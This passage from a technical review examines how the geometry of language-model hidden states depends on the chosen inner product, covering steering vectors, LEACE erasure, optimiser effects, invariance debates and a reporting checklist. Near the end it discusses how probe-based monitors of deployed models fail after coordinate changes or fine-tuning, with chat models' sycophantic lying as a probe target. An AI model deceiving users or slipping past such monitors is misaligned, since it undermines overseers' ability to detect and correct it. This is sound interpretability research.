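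Researchers can also choose a steering strength by measuring its effects. For seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the strongest useful setting that kept the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On fresh data, 37.5 per cent of the nonzero settings chosen under the 1-point limit still shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 per cent under the 3-point limit. CAA vectors also clearly outperformed random vectors of the same length and control vectors with the same off-target KL divergence. The second control is more informative here because KL divergence, unlike length, doesn't depend on the coordinates.

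*Angular Steering* (2025) addresses the same problem by rotating the hidden state through a chosen angle instead of adding a vector. This removes the sensitivity to the layer's scale, but defining an angle or a rotation requires an inner product.

### Erasing a concept without choosing a norm

A researcher may want to remove a concept so that no linear probe can recover it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state. This holds for every convex loss, including logistic loss.

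Let δ be the difference between the means of two classes, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the hidden states. An edit that replaces h with h − D(h − μ) makes the class means equal if Dδ = δ. Many matrices D satisfy this condition, including the Euclidean projection onto δ. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses

D* = δβᵀ / (βᵀδ), with β = Σ⁻¹δ.

The edit subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, and the readout β determines that multiple. This readout has the same direction as LDA's, and the edit is equivariant for the same reason.

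Theorem 4.2 of the paper gives the stronger result that LEACE has the smallest mean squared edit for every inner product M at once. A short calculation confirms this for two classes and an invertible Σ.

1. Write any other eraser as D = D* + E. Both satisfy Dδ = δ, so Eδ = 0.
2. The average of the edit times its own transpose is DΣDᵀ. Expanding it produces the cross term EΣD*ᵀ = EΣβδᵀ/(βᵀδ). Since Σβ = δ, this equals Eδδᵀ/(βᵀδ), which is zero.
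3. Therefore DΣDᵀ = D*ΣD*ᵀ + EΣEᵀ.
4. The mean squared length of the edit under M is the trace of MDΣDᵀ. The extra part, the trace of MEΣEᵀ, is the mean squared length of E(h − μ), which is never negative.

Adding a constant to the edit can only lengthen it, so LEACE is also the best choice among affine maps. The paper illustrates the difference with four equally common states.

| State | Class | Euclidean projection | LEACE |
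|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | + | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | − | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | + | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | − | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Here δ = (0, 2). Both methods make the classes indistinguishable, but the mean squared edit is 2 for the Euclidean projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE's edit is smaller because the second coordinate is the first coordinate plus the class label, and LEACE removes only the label.

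Projecting out a readout as if it were a displacement can leave class information behind. In the earlier probe example, δ was (1, 0), the correlation within each class was 0.9, and LDA's readout of (1, −0.9) reached an AUROC of 0.95. Projecting that readout out with the Euclidean inner product leaves a mean difference of (0.45, 0.50), and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly fits a classifier and projects its weights out. *LEACE* compared this method with its own on parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left none that a linear classifier could use.

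The choice of projection can also change a conclusion about a model. The researchers erased parts of speech before every block of several language models, once with LEACE and once with SAL, which removes the same subspace by Euclidean orthogonal projection. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. The paper concludes that, using SAL alone, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. SAL also leaves out the mean μ, so the difference in inner product may not explain the whole gap.

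The theorem requires one fixed M for all hidden states, so it doesn't cover the Fisher metric, which changes with the context. It also concerns only the average edit over the data used to estimate Σ, and it doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Even a linear score can still rank the classes when their means are equal. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, notes this limitation.

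The LEACE implementation sometimes reintroduces the Euclidean inner product. LEACE can lengthen hidden states, and in some models repeated erasure made them grow without limit. To prevent this, the implementation mixes LEACE with the orthogonal projection until the total variance is no larger than before erasure. The mixture still erases the concept, but it depends on the choice of coordinates and no longer makes the smallest possible edit.

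### Adding vectors that the output ignores

Steering vectors may also be non-unique even when the coordinates stay fixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider the Jacobian J from the steered layer to the logits. Adding αv to a hidden state changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which one represents the concept.

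This is correct for a single context. But J changes with the context, so adding v₀ leaves the output unchanged in general only if v₀ lies in the null space for every prompt. Adding the same number to every coordinate meets this condition in a LayerNorm model. Just after the last layer of an RMSNorm model, however, the null space for each prompt usually contains only the direction of that prompt's hidden state, so two prompts whose hidden states aren't parallel share no null direction.

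Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then generated text for 100 new prompts, using either v or v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, and scored the trait with existing classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores by Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.2 negligible.

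They also compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25. They concluded that geometrically distinct vectors are behaviourally equivalent. The evidence for this is weak for several reasons.

The random vectors had length 1, but the length of v depended on the activations. If v has length 5, adding a perpendicular unit vector rotates it by 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2 per cent. In that case, the test shows only that steering tolerates small errors in the vector.

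An appendix reports a fairer version, in which the random vector is as long as v. Adding it moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as adding v had. To first order, a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding the random vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry alone should make this ratio less than 1, because replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of the combined change, which is within about 7 per cent of the reported value in nine of the ten cases. These distances include any shift shared by all logits, which doesn't affect the predictions, so they may overstate how much the output changed.

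Steering with v may also have had little effect. The tables of trait scores compare steered texts with each other, and only a plot includes the unsteered model. If v shifts a trait by less than 0.2, leaving the model unsteered also counts as equivalent to v. The cosine of −0.54 makes a weak effect more likely. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should have pushed sentiment in opposite ways if both affected it strongly, but the scores differed by only 0.19. Weak average effects would not be unusual, since *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which CAA vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs.

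A small Cohen's d doesn't prove equivalence either. Two independent sets of 100 texts from the same steered model would give an absolute d of about 0.11 on average, so the values of 0.119 and 0.131 are close to what chance alone would produce. Any single comparison is uncertain by about ±0.28. An equivalence test would require the whole confidence interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance and set well below the effect of v.

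Other results exceed the 0.2 threshold. With 50 random vectors per trait, the mean was 0.24 to 0.29 in three of ten cases. In another experiment, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to compute v. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would normally make d smaller.

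They estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they haven't verified its connection to J. With one hidden state per prompt, that covariance has a rank of at most 199, so at a width of 4,096, at least 95 per cent of the dimensions would look unused in any model. Adding a vector along a direction in which hidden states never vary can still have a large effect on the logits.

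A weaker version of the claim remains plausible because the pullback Fisher metric G has only a few large eigenvalues in any one context.

1. Average G over many prompts, including the effects on later tokens, and find the directions in which the average is smallest.
2. Add a vector along one of these directions to v, with the same length as v in the coordinates of the released weights.
3. On new prompts, compare the result with v, −v, no steering, and v plus a random vector of the same length.
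4. Measure the KL divergence between the predictions as well as the trait scores, and use an equivalence margin based on the measured effect of v.

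## Checking whether training makes Euclidean angles informative

Training ends at one of the many sets of weights that give the same predictions. If the optimiser and the penalties on the weights lead to similar angles in every run, a Euclidean cosine can carry information about a model that its predictions do not. The word2vec result mentioned earlier, in which a penalty on the vectors left only rotations free, suggests how this could happen.

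### Why penalising both sets of vectors fixes the angles

Put the final hidden states of the training contexts in the rows of a matrix X and the unembedding vectors in the rows of Y, so that XYᵀ contains every logit. Suppose the training loss includes the penalty ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖², the sum of all squared entries. A change of coordinates replaces X with XA⁻¹ and Y with YAᵀ. The logits stay the same, but the penalty becomes

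tr(S⁻¹N) + tr(SP), with S = AᵀA, N = XᵀX and P = YᵀY,

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

1. The penalty depends on A only through S. Following A with a rotation doesn't change S, so it doesn't change the penalty.
2. If N and P are invertible, the penalty is strictly convex in S and has its minimum at the only positive definite S for which SPS = N.
3. At that minimum, the transformed matrices A⁻ᵀNA⁻¹ and APAᵀ are equal. Such a factorisation of the logits is balanced.

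All balanced versions share the same S, so they differ only by rotations and have the same Euclidean angles. The penalty also fixes the shift b, because the sum of the unembedding vectors' squared lengths is smallest when the vectors have mean zero.

In the three-token model, P has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). With two training contexts, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), N is the identity and the penalty is 6. Balancing lowers the penalty to 5.46 and widens the angle between γ1 and γ2 from 90 to 106 degrees. Adding a third training context at (1, 1) makes N equal to P, so the original version is already balanced and the angle stays at 90 degrees. The angle that the penalty selects therefore depends on the training contexts.

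The solution is S = P^(−1/2)(P^(1/2)NP^(1/2))^(1/2)P^(−1/2), the geometric mean of P⁻¹ and N. For centred unembedding vectors, P⁻¹ gives the whitened inner product up to scale, and N is the hidden-state covariance up to scale if the hidden states also have mean zero. One can compute S for any trained model and use uᵀSv as an inner product on readouts that doesn't depend on the coordinates of the released weights. The closer S is to a multiple of the identity, the closer those weights are to balanced.

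Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the balanced solution for the next-token loss. As the penalty goes to zero, the vectors grow without bound, but their directions converge. The limiting directions depend only on which tokens follow which contexts in the training text, not on how often. Two contexts followed by the same set of tokens therefore end up with the same direction, a property that *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) calls subspace collapse. The result assumes that training can move each context's hidden state freely and that the model's width is at least the vocabulary size, but real models are far narrower.

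Weight decay also penalises a network's weights rather than its hidden states. With RMSNorm, decay on both the final gains and the unembedding matrix would make each gain equal in size to the length of the matching column. If developers exempt the gains, as many do, the penalty has no minimum, because it can always be lowered by shrinking a column and raising its gain to compensate. Queries and keys fit the theory better, since weight decay acts on both of their matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW, the usual optimiser with weight decay, has the same equilibria as a loss with an L2 penalty. It also finds that a common decay strength of 0.1 noticeably lowers the rank of the attention matrices.

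### A penalty on the product leaves cosines arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed recommender systems that score each item for each user by the dot product of two learned vectors. They compared two penalties, one applied to each set of vectors separately and the other to the matrix of their dot products. The second penalty depends only on the products, so rescaling the coordinates of the item vectors and applying the inverse rescaling to the user vectors does not change it.

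In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero without changing the recommendations. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable scales gave very different patterns of item similarity. The separate penalties gave a single pattern, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that pattern is the best measure of meaning.

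Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling the coordinates would violate the constraint, whereas normalising after training leaves the arbitrary scale in place. But the proof needs more vectors than it states. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length 1 but reduces the angle between them from 90 to 60 degrees. In d dimensions, ruling out every linear map except rotations takes at least d(d + 1)/2 vectors. For a model of width 4,096, that is 8.4 million, which is more than a vocabulary contains but far fewer than the contexts in a training corpus.

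### Gradient descent and nearly orthogonal concepts

Gradient descent can produce balance without any penalty. If the steps are very small and training can move X and Y freely, N and P change at the same rate, so N − P stays constant. Vectors that all start near zero therefore stay nearly balanced.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, used the bias of gradient descent to explain why unrelated concepts often look orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. In their model of language, a list of binary concepts describes everything a token can express. Each token sets the value of every concept, while a context sets some and leaves the rest open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" sets royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

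A context that fixes gender rules out half the tokens, and driving their probabilities to zero requires ever larger log-odds. A simplified version of this task has the loss L = exp(−uᵀv), where u is a difference between hidden states and v a difference between unembedding vectors. A gradient step of size η gives

u + ηLv and v + ηLu.

Each step multiplies u + v by 1 + ηL and u − v by 1 − ηL. The difference u − v shrinks while u and v grow without limit, so the cosine between u and v goes to 1. Jiang and colleagues call a concept matched if its displacement and its readout have the same direction.

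Orthogonality then follows in two steps. First, if the model's probabilities are exact, learning that the next word is French leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "reine" unchanged, so the readout for gender gives zero on the displacement for language in any coordinates. The second step is the only one that depends on training. If the language concept is matched, its readout points along that displacement, so the readouts for gender and language are orthogonal in the Euclidean sense.

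Jiang and colleagues state the result for concepts that are separated in a graph of statistical dependencies, but it holds in their model without this condition. "Roi" and "reine" are both French, so learning that the word is French only rules out other words, even if gender and language are correlated in the training text. This fits their simulations, which produced nearly orthogonal directions whether or not the concepts were dependent. So in this model, a right angle between two concepts' directions isn't evidence that the concepts are statistically independent.

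The simulations trained the vectors on random networks of concepts. The table gives average cosines between differences that represent the same concept.

| Concepts and optimiser | Between unembedding differences | Between hidden-state differences | Between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, stochastic gradient descent | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7, Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
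| 12, some tokens and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The match weakens as the set-up becomes more realistic, though Jiang and colleagues suggest that too little training may partly explain this. In LLaMA-2 7B, they compared differences between hidden states for the same passages in two languages with 27 concept directions among unembedding vectors. The French–Spanish difference aligned best with related language concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

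The simulated models are very different from a transformer. Their hidden states and unembedding vectors are entries in lookup tables, so training can move each one separately, whereas a transformer computes all its hidden states with shared weights and normalises them. The main theorem also assumes that the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens may not fix every concept and that real concepts may not be matched. The mechanism also doesn't explain every model, since the Euclidean inner product failed to separate concepts in Gemma-2B in the tests described earlier.

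### What Adam changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. In Adam's simplest form, every coordinate moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient determines which way. Suppose u and v start equal in the loss above, at (0.05, 0.01) for one concept and at (0.01, 0.05) for another. Gradient descent preserves both directions, so their cosine stays at 0.38. Sign updates push both concepts towards the direction (1, 1), so the cosine goes to 1. If the starting vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, sign updates push the concepts towards (1, 1) and (−1, 1) instead, and the cosine goes to 0.

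*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this dependence in small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Singh made pairs of networks that computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys, then trained both networks in each pair on the same data in the same order. After one step of Adam, their logits differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair with a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their products of the query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. With ordinary gradient descent, or a version of Adam that shares one scale across all coordinates, the pairs stayed as close as the controls. Weight decay doesn't remove the dependence on axes, because the penalty is the same after a rotation.

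Adam can also make raw cosines between unembedding vectors nearly useless. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the gradients of the loss with respect to all the unembedding vectors sum to zero at every step, so gradient descent leaves the mean of the vectors unchanged. Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare tokens, so its updates don't cancel and the mean drifts. This drift is the shift b, which doesn't change the softmax output. Coupled Adam prevents it by averaging the squared-gradient estimates over the vocabulary. The table shows results for models with 125 million parameters, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns give the correlation between the cosines of word vectors and human ratings of similarity.

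| Training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Correlation, Adam | Correlation, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 3.14 | 3.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10 billion | 3.07 | 3.03 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

At 20 billion tokens, the mean vector under Adam is 82 per cent as long as a typical token's vector. If all token vectors had equal length, the average cosine between them would be about 0.67. Subtracting the mean after training also removes the drift. The original analysis assumes tied embeddings, where the shift also affects the model's input.

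### Comparing cosines with known relationships

Some Euclidean measurements do follow relationships that people recognise. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied concepts with a natural distance, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine between two unit vectors is a smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance D² between the values. The squared length of the step from one vector to the other is

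2 − 2g(D²) ≈ −2g′(0)D².

The length of each small step along the curve of vectors is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between the values, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for whole paths.

Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar. For colours, the match with distance around the colour wheel was weaker. For twentieth-century years in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the vectors lay in almost perfect chronological order, but path length didn't match distance in years. After they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), the correlation was 0.99.

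The result for years is weaker evidence for the Euclidean inner product than it appears from the value of 0.99. Under any inner product, some rescaling of time makes path length fit exactly for any smooth curve, so the only evidence is that a rescaling as simple as a logarithm works. Dates needed no rescaling, but the model used for them outputs unit vectors for users to compare by cosine, unlike the hidden states of a language model. The text embeddings also fitted only after projection onto a few principal components, and the discarded components often contained clear structure.

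Word frequency can distort Euclidean cosines too. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine between two uses with the same meaning by about 0.01. At that rate, the cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common.

### What chance produces

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and have the same average, 1/d, so its cosine with a fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, the chance level given earlier. With many comparisons, some cosines will be larger. Twenty-seven concepts form 351 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would typically be about 3/√d by chance, or 0.05 at a width of 4,096.

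This baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely, but hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. For random displacements with the same covariance as the hidden states, the typical cosine is about 1/√r, where r is the participation ratio. If r is 50, the typical cosine is about 0.14, even at a width of 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 would be smaller than that, although it is more than six times 1/√d.

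Sampling noise also pulls cosines towards zero. One can measure this effect by splitting the examples for each concept in half and computing the cosine between the two estimates of the same direction. If this is 0.5 for both concepts, independent noise halves the cosine between their half-sample estimates, so an observed 0.2 corresponds to about 0.4 without noise.

### Repeating the measurement across training runs

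No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared angles between concepts across training seeds, checkpoints and inner products together. Several have repeated part of the process. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) refitted sets of directions on seven models and found average cosines of 0.66 to 0.77 between matched directions, against 0.05 to 0.07 for random ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders from another seed and found matches for 92 per cent of the directions in a small autoencoder, but only 55 per cent in a dictionary of 32,768 directions. Both papers reran the analysis on fixed representations, so they don't test whether retraining the language model would give the same angles.

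*Logic Before Language* (2026) retrained models from three seeds and found very similar patterns of CKA between layers, but CKA summarises whole layers rather than individual concepts. The two Pythia-160M models discussed earlier provide more direct evidence, because a rigid map aligned their hidden states almost as well as the best linear map did. This suggests that training determines much of the Euclidean geometry, although the error measure gives most weight to high-variance directions.

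A researcher can test a particular set of angles as follows.

1. Choose the concepts, examples and reading point before looking at any cosines.
2. Train or obtain at least five models that differ only in their random seed, and save several late checkpoints of each.
3. Compute every pairwise cosine with the Euclidean, whitened, averaged Fisher and balanced inner products. Subtract the mean from the unembedding vectors first.
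4. Repeat the calculation with shuffled concept labels and with each half of the examples.
5. For each inner product, correlate the list of cosines between seeds and between checkpoints, and report how much each individual cosine varies.

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applies a similar design to whole layers, with ten seeds per training objective and correlations across all 45 pairs of runs. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so error bars should come from resampling models instead of pairs.

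| Euclidean cosine across seeds | Across inner products | What one can report |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | A regularity of models trained this way |
| Stable | Different | A regularity that holds for the named inner product |
| Varies | Whitened or Fisher cosine is stable | The stable cosine, with its inner product |
| Varies | No stable cosine | A property of one training run |

Stability across seeds doesn't show that the angle comes from the language data, because all the runs use the same optimiser. In the Coupled Adam experiments, the correlation with human ratings varied by only a few hundredths between seeds, but changing one step of the optimiser raised it from 0.05 to 0.57. Training with a second optimiser or a different weight decay is therefore a more demanding test than training with another seed, if the budget allows it.

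## Deciding whether a claim about a model must be invariant

A cosine that stays the same across training runs is a regularity of the training process, but it can still differ after someone rewrites the trained weights without changing the model's predictions. Researchers disagree about whether such a cosine counts as a finding about the model.

### Three positions on invariance

Yao and colleagues take the strictest view. They argue that a quantity is not a property of a function if it differs between two sets of weights that compute that function. Researchers should state the changes of coordinates under which each claim holds. These should include at least the changes that can be produced, at the point where the representation is read, by switching to other weights that compute the same function. They add that invariance alone means little, because any statement can be weakened until it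 is invariant. A claim is more informative if it holds under a wider range of changes.

Mazaheri applied this rule by excluding any quantity that changes when each layer's vectors are rescaled. The study transplanted vectors between prompts and used the rank of the donor's concept in the vocabulary to measure how strongly that concept showed up a few layers later. On a logarithmic scale of rank, a middle layer carried 25 to 38 times as much of the concept as any earlier layer outside a narrow window. Converting rank to a percentile is also invariant, but it could not locate the effect. It gave ratios of only 1.1 to 2.7, which were compatible with no difference, because percentiles barely distinguish rank 1 from rank 25.

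A common reply is that a mechanism is more than the function it computes. Two programs can sort a list by different algorithms and return the same result, so a network's outputs alone don't show which algorithm it uses. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, point out that a transformer could carry out gradient descent while storing the intermediate results in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer. They trained small attention-only transformers to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt. In one version, they shuffled the coordinates before each attention block and restored the order afterwards. The weights could have adapted to a fixed shuffle, so the researchers drew a new one on every pass, which kept the network from relying on particular coordinates.

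The resulting weights were regular enough to yield an explicit rule, in which each layer moves the examples' features and labels towards those of similar examples. Averaged over five training runs, the two versions' predictions agreed with an R² above 0.98. This doesn't prove that the ordinary networks follow the same rule, since different computations can produce the same behaviour. But the experiment suggests that a claim about a mechanism should still hold after a change of coordinates, though it need not hold for every network that computes the same function. For example, the claim that attention brings the answer to the last position in the middle layers can meet this standard.

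One can also object that the trained weights are the object of study. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about those weights, but argue that it is a property of the weights and the training procedure together. Anyone who generalises from it therefore has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs.

The remaining position is that researchers may choose an inner product if they name it and give a criterion for the choice. Park and colleagues, for example, required concepts that can vary independently to be orthogonal. In their study of truthfulness, Ying and colleagues wanted to predict how well probes transfer between datasets, so they compared probes by the correlation between their scores. This amounts to using the covariance of the test texts' hidden states as the inner product. The hidden states had fewer than 100 effective dimensions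 out of 8,192, so most of the directions included in the Euclidean cosine could hardly affect a classification. Such a criterion is useful because the chosen inner product can fail to meet it.

### Where the inner product comes from

These positions are compatible with the same algebra. Any inner product gives the same angles in every version of a model if its matrix changes along with the coordinates. When a readout u becomes Au, M has to become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, and then

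(Au)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹)(Av) = uᵀMv.

This also holds for the Euclidean inner product. In the three-token model, the change of coordinates with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the identity matrix into the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under this matrix, the new vectors γ1 = (1, 0) and γ2 = (1, 1) are still at 90 degrees. The 45-degree angle given earlier came from using the identity matrix in the new coordinates instead.

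However, calculating the new matrix requires knowing A, and therefore which version came first. Suppose two people each receive one of the versions without knowing A or which version came first. If both use the identity, one finds 90 degrees and the other 45, and neither can show that the other is wrong. If both whiten the unembedding vectors, each computes a matrix from their own weights, and both find 120 degrees (a cosine of −0.5).

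The dispute is therefore about where the inner product comes from. An inner product taken from a record, such as the coordinates in which a developer released the weights, supports claims about that release. One computed by a rule that anyone can apply to any version, such as whitening, supports claims about all equivalent versions, although researchers still have to justify the rule.

### The older dispute over flat and sharp minima

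A similar argument arose over flat minima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Many researchers thought that networks generalise better to new data if training ends at a flat minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can change while the network's function stays the same.

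A network with two positive weights and output w₂ max(w₁x, 0) shows why. It is trained to give 1 when x = 1, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every x. At a minimum of the loss, its second derivatives form a matrix H with rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). The trace of H, a common measure of sharpness, is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for the equivalent weights (10, 0.1).

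Dinh and colleagues also considered the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. For networks of this type with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights. It is the same for all equivalent versions of a network, but we can't use it to rank minima.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, replied that the usual calculation leaves out a metric G, which researchers implicitly set to the identity. They use the trace of G⁻¹H and transform G along with the weights. If the weights are rewritten as 10w₁ and w₂/10, the identity becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100, and the trace is 2 again. This works for any metric, so invariance alone is no reason to prefer the Fisher metric. A practical reason to use the Fisher metric, or some others,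 is that standard software recomputes them correctly in the new coordinates.

The reply from Kristiadi and colleagues doesn't settle the original example, because it treats (10, 0.1) as a new description of the weights (1, 1). In the example from Dinh and colleagues, (10, 0.1) is a different set of weights that another training run might have found in the same space. If the metric is the identity throughout that space, the sharpness at (10, 0.1) really is 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries of this kind to future work. The numbers are the same under both readings, so the weights alone don't determine which one applies.

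The same ambiguity exists for language models. One can treat the vectors Aγ as a new description of the released model and transform the inner product to match. One can also treat them as the vectors of another model that makes the same predictions, and apply the same measurement to both models. Yao and colleagues' argument relies on the second reading.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all sets of weights related by such a symmetry as a single point. In the example, that point is the product p = w₁w₂, and the loss ½(p − 1)² has curvature 1 for every equivalent set of weights. Miyagawa proves that for networks that fit their training data exactly, and under further assumptions, stable training limits the sharpness defined in this way, which limits the error on new data. Merging equivalent weights removes the dependence on the symmetry, but the definition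 still requires a choice of metric on the merged points. Measuring p in units half as large reduces the curvature to ¼.

Flatness can still be useful in practice. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima standard training finds tend to be flatter when they generalise well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that more recent work still finds this relationship, but also reports both sharp and flat models that generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. A quantity that depends on the coordinates can thus predict an outcome across networks trained in similar ways, but it can't fully explain the outcome, because one can change the quantity without changing the outcome. The same applies to Euclidean cosines.

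### What different claims need

How much invariance a claim needs depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Changes that must not affect the claim |
|---|---|
| Comparing separately trained models | Any change that new weights allow, made in each model independently |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Any such change, made to the model and the edit together |
| Describing one checkpoint | None, if the claim is only about the stored weights |
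| Monitoring a deployed model | Any change the developer might make between releases, with the monitor converted to match |

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a difference between their Euclidean angles may only reflect which equivalent version of each model the researcher has. Comparing what vectors do in each model avoids much of this problem. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between three models. Measured by AUROC above chance, each transferred probe did 81 to 91 per cent as well as the target model's own probe. Steering with transferred mean differences had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering with the target's own. These percentages are calculated from labels and outputs rather than lengths, but they fitted the maps between models with a ridge penalty, which is Euclidean.

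**Predicting interventions.** The effect of an edit on the output doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it can test predictions that do. Sadeghi and Becker used each direction's Euclidean cosine with the mean difference, and the strength it could have at a fixed KL divergence, to predict how strongly it would steer. Across 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept. The predicted sizes were less accurate. Near the best truthfulness probe in Gemma, the predicted effect was 0.33 times that of the mean difference, while the measured effect was 0.64. The correlations are evidence that the Euclidean inner product is useful for ranking these directions at these layers, since an arbitrary inner product would change the cosines but not the measured effects.

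A claim about a single checkpoint may not need to be invariant. For example, an engineer who wants to know how much damage rounding the weights to 8 bits will do needs the stored numbers, because rotating the residual stream would change the rounding errors. If the claim extends to other models trained in the same way, it needs evidence from repeated training runs.

**Monitoring.** Suppose a monitor of the three-token model raises an alarm when the readout β = (1, −1) gives a value above 2. For the hidden state (2, 1), it gives 1. If the developer releases an equivalent version with the change of coordinates above, the hidden state becomes (2, −1) and the old readout gives 3. The monitor then raises an alarm although no prediction has changed. The converted readout Aβ = (0, −1) gives 1 again.

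Further training can change more than the coordinates, and no conversion of this kind is guaranteed to correct for the other changes. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truthfulness and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 for the chat versions. A monitor therefore needs new tests on labelled examples after the model is updated.

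### Reporting a geometric claim

A report of a geometric claim should contain five items.

1. **Object.** State whether it is a displacement, a readout, a subspace or a number.
2. **Reading point.** Name the checkpoint, layer and token positions, and state whether the vectors come before or after normalisation.
3. **Inner product.** Give its matrix and the rule or record it comes from, including any texts used to estimate a covariance.
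4. **Procedure.** Describe every step, including penalties and rescaling, and which changes of coordinates the whole analysis survives.
5. **Conclusion.** State the purpose of the claim and the models it covers.

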